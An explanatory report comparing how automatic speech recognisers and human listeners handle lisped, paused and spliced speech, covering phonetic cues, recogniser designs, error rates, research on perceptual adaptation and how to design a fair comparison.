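# Speech recognition under altered pronunciation, timing and phonemes, compared with human listeners

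## Speech sounds, recognisers and how errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) is the conversion of recorded speech into text by computer. Dictation, captioning and voice assistants depend on it, as do some people who cannot easily type. ASR systems, called recognisers, are very accurate on clear speech read aloud by speakers like those in their training recordings, but speech that differs from this is harder for them to recognise.

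A speaker with a lisp may replace each /s/ in "six thin sisters sang" with the "th" of "thin", producing roughly "thikth thin thithterth thang". Another speaker may make all the sounds normally but stop for half a second in the middle of "sisters". An engineer could also assemble the sentence from syllables cut out of recordings of other words, such as "sis" from "crisis" and "ters" from "waters". This report examines how well people and recognisers understand such altered speech, and why. Noever and McKee (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox*, included distortions of all these kinds in an "auditory Turing test" and reported that people did much better than machines, though they recruited only nine listeners.

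### Phonemes and the cues that carry them

A phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another. English /s/ and /θ/ (the "th" of "thick") are separate phonemes because replacing /s/ with /θ/ turns "sick" into "thick". Linguists write phonemes between slashes because spelling does not reliably show them. The "x" in "six", for example, stands for two phonemes, /k/ and /s/.

The two sounds confused in a lisp, /s/ and /θ/, are similar. Both are fricatives, made by forcing air through a narrow gap to produce a hiss, and in both the vocal folds stay still. They differ in tongue position. Most American speakers put the tip of the tongue against the ridge behind the upper teeth for /s/ and slightly between the teeth for /θ/ (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2025).

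Vowels differ mainly in their formants, the frequency bands that the vocal tract amplifies for a given position of the tongue and lips. The two lowest formants, F1 and F2, account for most of the difference. Jurafsky and Martin give typical values of 268 and 2,416 Hz for the vowel of "tea", 903 and 1,695 Hz for "cat", and 295 and 817 Hz for "moo". The vowels of "tea" and "moo" have almost the same F1 and differ mainly in F2.

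Other cues depend on timing. A stop consonant such as /t/ or /d/ consists of a short silence, while the mouth is closed, and then a burst. The gap between the burst and the start of vocal fold vibration is the voice onset time, which helps to distinguish /t/ from /d/ and /k/ from /g/. Researchers measure it by marking both events on the recording and subtracting their times, as in *Speech Production Development in Mandarin-Speaking Children*. Duration is also a cue, as English speakers hold the vowel of "pad" longer than the vowel of "pat". Speeding up or slowing down a recording therefore changes several cues to phoneme identity, and a silence inserted in the wrong place can resemble the closure of a stop.

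None of these cues has a fixed value for a given phoneme, partly because of coarticulation. The tongue and lips start moving towards the next sound before they finish the current one, so each phoneme takes on some of the acoustics of its neighbours. The influence can reach across a whole word. *Phonetic Encoding of Coda Voicing Contrast under Different Focus Conditions* reports that speakers gave an initial /p/ a longer voice onset time when the word ended in /d/ than when it ended in /t/. *Variability in Vowel Production within and between Days* used isolated vowels because consonants alter vowels so much.

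Coarticulation also gives listeners information. *Why are listeners hindered by talker variability?* (Luthra, 2023) describes an experiment in which listeners identified vowels fairly well after researchers had replaced the middle of each vowel with silence, even when the beginning and end came from different speakers. This matters for spliced speech because a syllable keeps traces of the sounds that originally surrounded it. In American English the "t" of "waters" is a quick tap of the tongue, while "sisters" has a full /t/, so the splice described above contains a sound that an American speaker would not use there.

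The other reason is that people differ. In a recording of a 20-year-old American woman, Jurafsky and Martin find F1 of the vowel in "she" at 540 Hz, about twice their typical figure for the same vowel in "tea". The ranges of different phonemes also overlap. Luthra notes that one speaker's vowel in "heed" can have exactly the same F1 and F2 as another speaker's vowel in "hid". Speech scientists call this the lack of invariance. No lookup table from sound to phoneme could work for all speakers, yet people usually classify such vowels with almost no errors. Listeners also judge some cues relative to context. According to *Modelling representations in speech normalization of prosodic cues*, they can adjust their perception of voice onset time to how fast the speaker is talking.

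### From sound to text

A recogniser usually starts from a table of energies. Software slides a window of 25 milliseconds along the recording in steps of 10 milliseconds, and at each position (a frame) it measures the energy in 80 or 128 frequency bands. The bands are narrow at low frequencies and wide at high ones, roughly in line with human hearing. They follow the mel scale:

mel(f) = 1127 × ln(1 + f/700), with f in hertz.

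An average word in conversation lasts about 250 milliseconds, or about 25 frames. Because frames are spaced at a fixed interval, a drawled vowel fills more of them than a clipped one, and the recogniser's later stages have to allow for this variation in length.

An encoder then turns the frames into a sequence of vectors that represent the speech. Most current encoders are transformers, neural networks in which the vector at each position can use information from all the other positions through a learned weighting called attention. The main recogniser designs differ in how they turn these vectors into words.

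**CTC.** The simplest design uses connectionist temporal classification (CTC), which needs no separate decoder network. For every time step the model outputs one character, and a fixed rule then shortens the result. In their chapter on recognition, Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, use the word "dinner". If the rule only merged repeated letters, a run of n's would collapse into one and give "diner". CTC therefore adds a blank symbol, written here as a hyphen. The model may output

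d i - n n - n e r r r r - -

and the rule first merges repeats and then deletes blanks, which leaves "dinner". Blanks also cover silence. Many different alignments collapse to the same word, so the probability of a transcript Y given the audio X is a sum over all of them:

P(Y | X) = Σ P(A | X), over every alignment A that collapses to Y, where P(A | X) = p(a₁ | X) × p(a₂ | X) × … × p(a_T | X).

The product in CTC treats each character as independent of the others given the audio, so the output stage contains no language model, that is, no estimate of which letter and word sequences are likely. Course slides from Stanford (2022) show errors that result, such as "rehbilitation cru" for "rehabilitation crew" and "loogging bricks" for "lugging bricks", where the sounds are nearly right but the words are not English. Engineers usually correct this by adding the score of a separate language model,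 multiplied by a weight that they tune on held-out data. For the lisped sentence, a system with a low weight may output "thikth", while one with a high weight will output real words, possibly the wrong ones. Even without a language model, the encoder can use surrounding sounds, since its attention spans the recording.

Many CTC recognisers use an encoder, such as HuBERT, that was first trained on speech without transcripts. HuBERT's developers sorted short frames from 960 hours of audiobooks into 100 clusters of similar sounds, hid stretches of the audio, and trained the network to predict the cluster of each hidden frame. They then repeated the process with 500 clusters based on the output of the network's middle layer. To turn the encoder into a recogniser, developers add an output layer for letters and train it on some transcribed speech.

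**Encoder-decoder.** OpenAI's Whisper belongs to this family. It takes 30 seconds of audio at a time, which makes 3,000 frames, and the front end halves these to 1,500 vectors of 20 milliseconds each. A second transformer, the decoder, then writes the transcript one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it uses attention over the encoder's vectors together with everything it has written so far:

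P(Y | X) = p(y₁ | X) × p(y₂ | y₁, X) × p(y₃ | y₁, y₂, X) × …

The decoder is thus a language model conditioned on sound. When it reaches the lisped "thang", it has already transcribed "six thin sisters", and those words can raise the probability of "sang". There are no earlier words to help it recognise the opening "thikth" as "six". Beam search keeps several candidate transcripts at once, so later words may still favour one that begins with "six".

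In *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022), which introduced Whisper, OpenAI's researchers suspected that the decoder explained part of the system's robustness, but they could not separate its contribution from the encoder's. Text patterns learned in training also caused errors. Early versions tended to insert plausible but nearly always wrong names for the person speaking, because many training transcripts included speakers' names.

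**Speech-language models.** Here the decoder is a large language model (LLM) trained on text, usually far more than any collection of transcribed speech contains. A small network called a projector connects the speech encoder to the LLM. According to *Distilling LLM Semantic Priors into Encoder-Only Multi-Talker ASR with Talker-Count Routing* (2026), the projector shortens the encoder's output, which is much longer than the matching text, and maps it into the vector space that the LLM uses for words. In many models, the projected speech comes before the text input, and the LLM then generates the transcript. Canary-Qwen, one of the models in *Encoder Awakening via Adapters* (2026), joins a speech encoder to an LLM called Qwen3-1.7B.

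Developers differ in how much of such a system they train on speech. In the recipe that *Measuring the Redundancy of Decoder Layers in SpeechLLMs* (2026) examines, training changes only the projector, and the LLM keeps its weights from text. Other developers also train small add-on matrices inside the LLM. Either way, this design has the most word context, and a written prompt can add more. But the LLM receives the sound only through the encoder and projector. If those two turn a lisped /s/ into vectors that match /θ/, the LLM can only guess from context that the speaker meant something else.

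### Counting errors

The standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy is the word error rate (WER). A program aligns the output with a correct transcript, using the smallest possible number of edits, and counts the substituted words (S), deleted words (D) and inserted words (I). With N words in the correct transcript,

WER = 100 × (S + D + I) / N.

Suppose a recogniser turns "six thin sisters sang" into "thick thin sisters sang". That is one substitution in four words, or 25%.

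The WER can exceed 100% because N depends only on the correct transcript, while the output can be any length. If the recogniser returns "the kids in this is a thing", no word matches. The alignment with the fewest errors has four substitutions and three insertions, so the WER is 7/4, or 175%. A pause inside a word can also cause an insertion if the system writes the two halves as separate words.

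WER gives every word equal weight, and it is sensitive to spelling. An output of "6 thin sisters sang" would also score 25%, although nothing is wrong with it. Evaluators therefore normalise both texts before scoring by converting numbers to a common form, unifying British and American spellings, and often removing "um" and "uh". Published WERs are comparable only if they were calculated with the same normalisation.

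Character error rate (CER) applies the same formula to written characters, and researchers often use it for Mandarin. Phoneme error rate (PER) applies it to phonemes. "Thick" for "six" replaces one phoneme and drops another, giving two errors in the sentence's sixteen phonemes, or 12.5%.

### Unfamiliar speech, robustness and adaptation

Out-of-distribution speech is speech unlike what a model was trained on, and recognisers tend to have more trouble with it. Jurafsky and Martin collect error rates from around 2023 and 2024 that range from 1.4% on clearly recorded English audiobooks to 16.2% on interviews with African American speakers. Those recordings differ in speaking style as well as dialect. Conversation is harder to recognise than reading in any dialect, and the error rate was already 11% on telephone calls between family members, many of them in more standard English.

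For most commercial systems, nobody outside the company can check what was in the training data. OpenAI released Whisper's weights but not its 680,000 hours of training speech, and a collection that large may well include people who lisp. Researchers can therefore only presume that a given distortion is new to such a model. They can check the training data of OWSM, an open system with a similar design, because its developers used 180,000 hours of publicly available data.

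Two abilities can help with unfamiliar speech. Robustness is how well a listener or recogniser does on first hearing it. Adaptation is improvement from exposure to the speaker or the distortion. A listener might have either without much of the other.

A second task can reduce how much listeners understand without changing their overall rate of improvement. In *Perceptual adaptation to dysarthric speech is modulated by concurrent phonological processing*, Adank, Wang and colleagues (2025) played 192 people 40 sentences by a speaker with dysarthria, a disorder of the muscle control needed for speech. Some only listened, while others also judged written words. Those who had to decide whether a word had two or three syllables understood less of the speech overall and adapted less over the first ten sentences. Across all 40 sentences, though, their rate of improvement did not differ from that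 of the other groups.

*Speech perception under adverse conditions* points out that researchers have used "perceptual learning", "adaptation", "recalibration" and "retuning" for overlapping effects, choosing the term mostly by the task they gave their listeners. This makes the effects easy to confuse. "Lexically guided retuning" is a narrower term worth keeping separate. It refers to a listener's shift of a phoneme boundary after known words reveal which sound the speaker meant.

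Recognisers can also adapt. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights through further training, for instance on one person's recordings. In-context adaptation leaves the weights unchanged and places examples in the model's input. *In-Context Adaptation of Encoder-Decoder Models in Speech Recognition* (Meng, Goldwater and Tang, 2026) tested six models on English read by non-native speakers, measuring robustness as the error rate without examples and adaptation as the fall in that rate when examples were added. Without examples, Whisper had a WER of 7.8% and Qwen2.5-Omni, a speech-language model, had 5.5%. Adding other recordings of the same speaker with similar wording, plus their correct transcripts, reduced error rates by 25 to 30% across the models.

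Most tests of recognisers give the system no chance to adapt. It processes each clip separately, with the same weights and no memory of the previous clip, so its score measures robustness alone. A human listener adapts while hearing the same clips in a row. Someone who catches half the words in the first sentence and nearly all of them in the last may average 75%, the same score as a recogniser that gets 75% right throughout without adapting.

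## How listeners adjust to an unfamiliar speaker

Psychologists have mainly used two kinds of experiment to study how people get used to a speaker. In some, they alter a single phoneme and test whether listeners move the boundary between it and a similar phoneme. In others, they play words or sentences in an unfamiliar accent and measure how quickly or accurately people understand them. The single-phoneme experiments show more precisely what listeners learn, while the accent experiments are closer to ordinary conversation.

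### Retuning one sound

Norris, McQueen and Cutler (2003), in *Perceptual learning in speech*, tested whether listeners use the words they know to change how they classify a sound. They blended a Dutch woman's recordings of /f/ and /s/ into a sound that listeners found ambiguous, and used it to replace the final /f/ or /s/ in Dutch words. After "witlo", listeners could tell that the blend was meant as /f/, because "witlof" (chicory) is a Dutch word and "witlos" is not. After "naaldbo", it had to be /s/, because "naaldbos" (pine forest) is a word and "naaldbof" is not.

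In the first experiment, 49 people heard 100 words and 100 nonwords over about nine minutes and judged whether each was a real word, a task called lexical decision. One group heard the blend of /f/ and /s/ in place of the /f/ in 20 words, and a normal /s/ at the end of 20 other words. A second group heard a normal /f/ in the first 20 words and the blend in place of the /s/ in the other 20. A control group heard the blend only in nonwords. Everyone then classified five sounds ranging from "ef" to "es", six times each.

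People who had heard the blend in /f/ words labelled many more of these sounds as /f/ than people who had heard it in /s/ words. This shift is called lexically guided retuning. If the exposure had no effect, a difference this large would arise in fewer than one in a thousand such experiments (F(1,28) = 17.40, p < .001). The control group fell in between. Listeners accepted about 90% of the altered words as real, but took roughly 200 milliseconds longer than for normal words.

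The result had two other possible explanations. One was selective adaptation, in which people who hear many clear examples of /s/ become less willing to hear borderline sounds as /s/. The other was contrast, since listeners who heard the speaker's clear /s/ might have reasoned that the odd sound must be her /f/. Norris and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with 96 new listeners in six groups. One group heard only clear /f/ words and another only clear /s/ words, which should have been enough to cause selective adaptation. Two more groups heard the clear words along with the blend in nonwords, which should have allowed reasoning by contrast. The two groups within each of these pairs did not differ reliably, while the two groups who heard the blend in real words again differed strongly (F(1,29) = 30.11).

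However, compared with 16 people who had no exposure, only the listeners who learned that the blend was /f/ had clearly shifted. Norris and colleagues had spliced the blend onto vowels from recordings of /f/, and coarticulation in those vowels may have biased all the listeners towards /f/.

Listeners can retune without thinking about words. *The dynamic nature of speech perception* describes a version of the experiment in which people only counted the items they heard, and their later classifications were indistinguishable from those of people who had made word judgements.

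A listener's retuning carries over to later speech, whereas a recogniser's decoder uses context only to work out the words in the current clip. Norris and colleagues argued that knowledge of words acts as a training signal, and compared it to the error signal that adjusts a neural network's weights without affecting how the network processes the current input. A listener who has learned a speaker's odd /s/ this way can apply the adjustment to any word, including an unfamiliar name.

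Many laboratories have since repeated the experiment. In *Adaptive Speech Perception*, Cummings, Jaeger and colleagues analysed the largest collection so far, in which 1,280 American listeners each heard one of 16 talkers whose speech contained a blend of /s/ and /ʃ/ (the "sh" of "ship"). The boundary between the two sounds moved significantly for 13 of the 16 talkers, but the size of the shift varied a lot between talkers. Failure to find retuning with one talker is therefore weak evidence that listeners cannot retune.

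### Getting used to a whole accent

An accent alters many sounds at once. In *The Weckud Wetch of the Wast*, Maye, Aslin and Tanenhaus (2008) created an artificial accent by lowering vowels, so that "witch" became "wetch". Listeners heard about 20 minutes of *The Wizard of Oz* in this accent, and afterwards accepted more items like "wetch" as real words than before. Cristia, Seidl and colleagues (2012) note in *Linguistic Processing of Accented Speech Across the Lifespan* that the learning also transferred to words that were not in the story. This suggests that listeners had learned something about the vowels, not just memorised particular words.

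Listeners can start adjusting to a natural accent much sooner. In *Rapid adaptation to foreign-accented English*, Clarke and Garrett (2004) played English sentences by a native speaker or a Spanish-accented speaker and asked listeners whether a printed word matched one they had heard. Listeners were slower at first with the accented speaker. *Processing changes when listening to foreign-accented speech* (Romero-Rivas, Martin and Costa, 2015) reports that this difficulty decreased after one minute of exposure, and Cristia and colleagues report that response times could catch up with those for the native speaker in under a minute.

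Some of the early improvement in any such experiment probably comes from practice at the task. In *Exposure to nonnative-accented speech reduces listening effort and improves social judgments*, listeners improved fastest over the first ten trials, and by a similar amount whether the accent was native or not. Practice alone would not explain why responses to accented speech caught up with responses to native speech in Clarke and Garrett's experiment, unless listeners who heard a native speaker were already responding about as fast as they could.

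Learning about one accented speaker is less useful if it does not help with the next. Bradlow and Bent (2008), in *Perceptual adaptation to nonnative speech*, had native English listeners transcribe sentences in noise and then tested them on a Chinese-accented speaker. Cristia and colleagues describe how the results depended on whom people had heard first:

| Speech heard before the test | Result with the Chinese-accented test speaker |
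|---|---|
| Five unaccented speakers | Baseline |
| One other Chinese-accented speaker | No better than baseline |
| Five Chinese-accented speakers | Better than baseline |
| The test speaker | Better than baseline, by about as much as after five speakers |

Hearing five Chinese-accented speakers in advance helped listeners as much as hearing the test speaker in advance. None of the training with Chinese-accented speech helped them understand a Slovakian-accented speaker, so they had not become better at understanding foreign accents in general.

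Later work has made the advantage of training with several speakers less certain. Bradlow, Bassard and Paller (2023), in *Generalized perceptual adaptation to second-language speech*, used four speakers with different first languages, each serving as a training speaker for some listeners and a test speaker for others. After 60 sentences, learning sometimes transferred to a new speaker and sometimes did not, whether listeners had trained with one speaker or several. Even training with the test speaker was not consistently better than training with someone else.

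Listeners who hear several speakers instead of one also usually hear a wider range of pronunciations. In *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, Aoki and Zellou (2025) separated the number of speakers from the range of pronunciations by shifting the pitch and formants of some sentences so that one Mandarin-accented speaker seemed to be several. They concluded that the impression of several speakers can alone help listeners understand a new speaker.

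Researchers know less about what happens over weeks. In *From first encounters to longitudinal exposure*, Xie and Kurumada (2024) followed 70 American listeners through five online sessions in three weeks. They studied /d/ at the end of a word, which Mandarin-accented speakers of English often pronounce so that "feed" sounds like "feet" to Americans. In each session, 32 of the listeners made word judgements on 180 items from a Mandarin-accented speaker, and the other 38 did the same with a native speaker. Three times per session, both groups classified ten Mandarin-accented test words as ending in /d/ or /t/.

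Accuracy on the accented /d/ words rose from 44% to 62% in the group exposed to the accent and from 41% to 68% in the group exposed to native speech. Xie and Kurumada had expected the accent group to improve more, but the difference between the groups was not significant. Both groups started below the 50% expected from guessing because the accented /d/ misled them. Accuracy on /t/ words fell slightly, so at least part of the change came from listeners being more willing to answer /d/.

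Chance is an unlikely explanation, because in simulations the experiment had a more than 95% probability of detecting an effect as large as the one in an earlier single-session study. Xie and Kurumada suggest instead that the native recordings may have helped people notice what was different about the accent, or that the test words were enough to learn from. Each listener heard 150 test words over the three weeks and, even without being told the answers, may have noticed that the words fell into two clusters with different burst durations. If so, the test itself helps listeners adapt, which makes a true "no exposure" group hard to arrange.

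Listeners' gains in accuracy can last from one session to the next. Xie and Kurumada describe a study by Bieber and others (2023) in which eight people heard 750 sentences by 60 NATO officers, 44 of them non-native speakers, over five to ten days. Accuracy rose by about 15% in the first block of 50 sentences and more slowly after that, with no significant loss between sessions. Experiments with a single delayed test have had mixed results. One found a benefit a week after three and a half minutes of exposure, and another found none after seven to ten days.

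### Adaptation as belief updating

The ideal adapter account offers one explanation for many of these results. Kleinschmidt and Jaeger set it out in *Robust speech perception* (2015), building on the model in Kleinschmidt and Jaeger (2011), *A Bayesian belief updating model of phonetic recalibration and selective adaptation*. On this account, a listener has beliefs about how a speaker's examples of each phoneme are distributed along an acoustic cue, including their average value and their spread. Each new example changes these beliefs according to Bayes' rule:

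P(beliefs | examples) ∝ P(examples | beliefs) × P(beliefs)

The last term is the prior, which holds what the listener expected before hearing the speaker. If the distributions are bell-shaped (normal), the updated estimate of the mean is a weighted average of the old mean and the new examples:

μ_new = (κ × μ_old + n × x̄) / (κ + n)

Here n is the number of examples, x̄ is their average and κ is the weight of the prior. The weight acts like a number of examples the listener has already heard, so a listener who is more confident in the prior needs more evidence to change their mind.

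Take an invented example in which the cue is the frequency where a hiss is strongest. A listener expects /s/ to average 7,000 Hz, with a weight of 10. A new speaker then produces 20 examples of /s/ that average 5,500 Hz, in words that make it clear that /s/ is meant. The new mean is

(10 × 7,000 + 20 × 5,500) / (10 + 20) = 6,000 Hz.

Suppose the listener also expects /ʃ/ at 4,000 Hz, and the two phonemes are equally common and equally spread out. The boundary between them then lies halfway between their means. It moves from 5,500 Hz to 5,000 Hz, so a sound at 5,200 Hz that used to count as /ʃ/ now counts as /s/.

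The change is a matter of degree. With a boundary m and a standard deviation σ for both phonemes, the probability that a sound x is /s/ is

P(/s/ | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(μ_s − μ_ʃ)(x − m) / σ²)).

If σ is 1,000 Hz, the probability for the sound at 5,200 Hz rises from 29% to 60%. (This holds the spread constant for simplicity, while Kleinschmidt and Jaeger's model updates it as well.)

A weight of 10 is probably too low. When Cummings and colleagues fitted a model of this kind to their retuning data, the best weight for the category means was about 49. Their listeners heard 20 altered words, as in the example. With that weight, the mean of /s/ would only fall to about 6,565 Hz and the boundary to about 5,283 Hz, so the sound at 5,200 Hz would still be classified as /ʃ/.

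The model needs a phoneme label for each example. In Norris and colleagues' experiment, the words provided those labels. The computer model in *Recognizing Speech in a Novel Accent* (Moulin-Frier and Arbib, 2013) also gets them from words. It estimates which word the speaker is saying and uses that estimate to update the probabilities that link the speaker's sounds to the listener's phonemes. On average, this improved its recognition of later words, even with a fairly small amount of training speech. A wrong estimate would shift the probabilities in the wrong direction, so the method depends on recognizing enough words correctly at the start.

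Kleinschmidt and Jaeger showed that belief updating can also account for selective adaptation, which moves the boundary in the opposite direction to retuning. Someone who hears the same perfect /b/ over and over should conclude that this speaker's /b/ varies very little. The listener then expects a narrower range of /b/ sounds, and borderline sounds no longer fit within it.

Listeners watched a speaker say "aba" or "ada" up to 256 times, with a soundtrack that was either clear or ambiguous. With the ambiguous sound, retuning appeared after a few repetitions and then faded, while selective adaptation to the clear sound kept growing. A model that used only the sound accounted for 14% of the variation in these results, and a version that combined the sound with the lip movements accounted for 67%.

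Tan and Jaeger (2024), in *Learning to understand an unfamiliar talker*, tracked adaptation step by step in 119 American listeners. Three groups heard words like "dill" and "till" from speakers whose boundary between /d/ and /t/ lay at a voice onset time of 25, 35 or 65 milliseconds. As the ideal adapter account predicts, listeners shifted their own boundary towards the speaker's, and shifted it further with more exposure. However, their progress slowed before they reached the speaker's boundary. The formula for the mean also gives smaller and smaller steps, but these converge on the speaker's own average. Tan and Jaeger suggest that in the first minutes, people may choose among the kinds of speaker they already know, which would restrict how far they can adapt.

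### Rival explanations

Maye and colleagues found in a control experiment that listeners' learning was specific to the direction in which the vowels had moved. This suggests that listeners don't accept "wetch" for "witch" simply because they have become more tolerant of odd sounds, since they should then have accepted shifts in other directions too.

Eye movements provide further evidence against greater tolerance. Cristia and colleagues describe a study by Dahan and others in which a speaker pronounced "bag" with a vowel like that of "beg", but said "back" normally. Listeners who knew this looked less often at a picture of a bag when they heard the start of "back" than did listeners who had heard "bag" pronounced normally. They had learned to rule out "bag", whereas greater tolerance would only have led them to consider more words.

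Grohe and Weber (2016), in *The Penefit of Salience*, trained Germans on an artificial accent in which "Balken" (beam) became "Palken". Training made accented words easier to recognise, but it did not make listeners hesitate over normal words such as "Palme" (palm tree), which begins like the accented "Balken". Listeners may therefore learn to understand an accent before they fully apply it to other words.

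Another explanation is normalisation, in which the auditory system judges each cue relative to recent sounds, for instance by subtracting their average. This requires no knowledge of words or phonemes. Normalisation clearly happens to some extent. *Acoustic–phonetic and auditory mechanisms of adaptation in the perception of sibilant fricatives* reports that white noise, filtered to match the average spectrum of syllables beginning with /z/, shifted the boundary between /s/ and /ʃ/ much as the syllables themselves did.

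Normalisation seems better suited to differences between voices than between accents. In *Speaker and Accent Variation Are Handled Differently*, Kriengwatana, Terry and colleagues (2016) trained 80 Australian students and 24 Dutch speakers to tell apart two Dutch vowels, roughly those of "bit" and "bet", spoken by one person. Both groups could then classify the same vowels from a new Dutch speaker, even one of the other sex, but failed with a new speaker who had a Flemish accent. In a second experiment, Australians who were told after each response whether they were right could classify the Flemish vowels too.

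Listeners heard the vowels in isolation, so they could not use surrounding words to work out which vowel was intended. Kriengwatana and colleagues concluded that people adjust to a new voice automatically but need some form of feedback to adjust to a new accent. In conversation, recognising the words can provide that feedback.

In Norris and colleagues' experiment, listeners who heard the same blend in nonwords did not retune. Cummings and colleagues point out that, as an explanation of retuning, this rules out only normalisation that ignores phonemes. A system that first infers the phoneme and then adjusts its expected cue values for that phoneme would treat the blend differently in "witlof" and in a nonword.

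A change in decision-making could also produce the result. A listener whose perception had not changed might become more inclined to answer "s" when unsure. Cummings and colleagues built mathematical models of this explanation, of normalisation and of updated phoneme categories, and fitted each model to 89,600 responses from their 1,280 listeners. They compared every pair of models in each of 32 exposure conditions. Only five of the 96 comparisons showed a significant difference, and no model was consistently better.

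Retuning experiments therefore show that word knowledge changes how people classify a speaker's sounds, but not which part of the process changes. The fitted weight of 49 is likewise meaningful only if category updating is the right model. Cummings and colleagues think researchers could distinguish between the explanations by choosing sounds for which the three models make different predictions. Most experiments so far have not done this.

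Romero-Rivas and colleagues recorded electrical brain responses in 20 Spanish listeners. A response about 200 milliseconds after a word, which reflects analysis of its acoustics, stayed weaker for foreign-accented than for native speech. A later response, at about 400 milliseconds, which reflects difficulty recognising a word and its meaning, became smaller as the accented speech went on. They inferred that listeners had become better at recognising words but not at analysing their sounds. However, the accented sentences came from four speakers whose native languages were French, Greek, Italian and Japanese. This mixture offered little consistent sound pattern to learn, so listeners might still adjust to the sounds of a single speaker they hear at length.

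### When listeners do not adjust

People sometimes fail to adapt to accents of their own language. Grohe and Weber describe experiments by Floccia and others in which listeners from north-eastern France responded more slowly to a southern French accent and did not improve over the session. Adank and McQueen found that after hearing more Flemish-accented speech, Dutch listeners who were unfamiliar with the accent were no faster at deciding whether words named living things.

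The Flemish speech in that exposure phase came from a different person than the test words, which may explain the failure. Trude and Brown-Schmidt kept the speaker the same and found that listeners adapted to an English accent after about four minutes. The listeners heard a man who pronounced "bag" with the vowel of "bake" and a woman who did not. When they heard "back", they ruled out "bag" faster if the man was speaking, so they had learned about his accent in particular.

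Retuning can be just as specific. Eisner and McQueen (2005), in *The specificity of perceptual learning in speech processing*, repeated the Dutch experiment with /f/ and /s/ and then changed the voice in the test. The shift remained when they attached the original speaker's consonants to other people's vowels. It disappeared when the consonants also came from someone else, unless listeners had heard that person's consonants spliced into the original speaker's words.

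Grohe and Weber note that Kraljic and Samuel found that listeners apply what they learn about one speaker's stops, such as /d/ and /t/, to new speakers, but don't do so for fricatives. This fits the ideal adapter account if listeners transfer learning only between speakers whose sounds are similar, as Kleinschmidt and Jaeger propose. One speaker's unusual voice onset times for stops may be much like another's, whereas fricatives can carry more information about who is talking.

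A listener also has to decide whether an odd sound is typical of the speaker. Kleinschmidt and Jaeger cite an experiment by Kraljic and others (2008) in which people showed no retuning when the speaker had a pen in her mouth. The pen explained the odd sound, so listeners had no reason to expect that sound once she took the pen out. A lisp isn't temporary in this way, so it makes sense for listeners to learn it.

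People do not always make this inference. Liu and Jaeger (2020), in *Talker-specific pronunciation or speech error*, gave listeners other reasons to excuse the odd sounds, for example by placing the sounds in tongue twisters, where the speaker might have slipped. Listeners mostly retuned anyway. Liu and Jaeger concluded that people can take only some kinds of information into account while following speech. Listeners may find it easier to account for a visible pen than for the likelihood of a slip of the tongue.

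Listeners also differ, partly because of the languages they speak. In *The Language-Specificity of Phonetic Adaptation to Talkers*, Cutler, Burchfield and Antoniou (2023) tested whether listeners retuned their boundary between /f/ and /s/ in Mandarin and in English. In Mandarin, both native speakers and native English speakers who had learned Mandarin later retuned. In English, the native English speakers retuned but the native Mandarin speakers did not, even though they were very good at telling which English items were real words. Knowing the words was apparently not enough for them to retune.

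Experience with an accent also helps listeners understand it. Cristia and colleagues describe an experiment in which people from London and Glasgow judged whether spoken sentences were true. The Londoners were slower with Glaswegian speech, while the Glaswegians were equally fast with both accents, probably because they often hear southern English speech in the media. Expectations can also affect understanding. In another study they describe, listeners understood the same American recording less accurately when it came with a photograph of an Asian face than with a white one.

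Some researchers have found smaller boundary shifts in older adults and taken this as a sign that phoneme categories become less flexible with age. Cummings and colleagues object that the smaller shifts could instead come from a difference in decision-making.

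## Setting up a fair comparison between people and recognisers

Listeners can start adapting to a new speaker within a minute, while most recognisers process each clip independently. A researcher who overlooks this may mistake listeners' adaptation for robustness. Smaller decisions, such as how often listeners may replay a clip and whether a spelling mistake counts as a wrong word, can also create or hide a gap between people and machines.

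### Preparing the clips and finding listeners

A researcher comparing people with a recogniser on lisped speech first needs to prepare several strengths of the distortion, for instance by replacing a quarter, half or all of the /s/ sounds with /θ/. With only one strength, people and the recogniser might all score close to 100% or close to zero, and the test would reveal no difference.

The effect of a distortion can also depend on its direction. *AI-Guided Learning* (2026) describes a comparison of people and a recogniser at eight playback speeds, from a quarter of normal speed to double. Above normal speed, the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99, but any two sets of scores that fall steadily over a few speeds will correlate strongly. Slowing the speech down lowered people's scores much less, so results at double speed are a poor guide to results at half speed.

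Each sentence also needs a clean recording by the same speaker, because one set of sentences may be harder than another. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven dictation systems on English messages that one person read in a quiet room, with a fan running, or in a whisper. Every system made fewer errors with the fan on than in the quiet room, presumably because the messages read with the fan on were easier. Mansoor and colleagues warn against comparing the conditions because each had its own messages. To measure the effect of whispering, they also used recordings of 107 speakers reading the same text normally and in a whisper.

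No listener should hear two versions of a sentence, because the easier one would reveal the words. In *The Cadenza lyric intelligibility prediction (CLIP) dataset*, Roa-Dabike, Cox and colleagues (2026) used three versions of each of 3,700 sung phrases, one clean and two with simulated hearing loss. They divided the 11,100 clips among 111 listeners so that nobody heard the same phrase twice. A test of the lisp, with a clean version and three strengths, would need four groups of listeners, each hearing a different version of a given sentence. A recogniser that keeps no memory between clips can process all four versions.

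People and recognisers should get the same clips under conditions as similar as possible. A recogniser with attention can use the whole clip at every step, whereas a person who hears it once has to remember it while typing. Replays reduce this difference. Roa-Dabike and colleagues played every clip exactly twice, which also made the listeners comparable with each other.

When a speaker has a lisp, a listener told to type what they hear may write "thick" while knowing that the speaker meant "sick". The researcher should ask listeners for the intended words, and give a speech-language model the same instruction in its prompt. To measure robustness, the researcher can change the speaker from clip to clip or analyse each listener's first few clips separately. To measure adaptation, the researcher should keep one speaker and track the score over time.

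When testing a recogniser, the researcher has to check that the audio reached the model. Many applications first run a voice activity detector, which discards audio it classifies as silence. When Mansoor and colleagues ran one before Whisper, the model's WER on whispered speech rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. An empty transcript may therefore come from the surrounding software, and the researcher should count such cases separately.

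Training is harder to equalise between people and recognisers. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* reports a word error rate of 5.8% for a person on clear audiobook recordings and 1.4% for a system trained on recordings from the same collection. On other collections, systems trained on those audiobooks made about twice as many errors as a person. The people had no special training for the audiobooks, so the two audiobook scores measured different abilities. Similarly, a recogniser fine-tuned on a speaker's lisped speech would be better compared with the speaker's family, who are used to the lisp, than with strangers.

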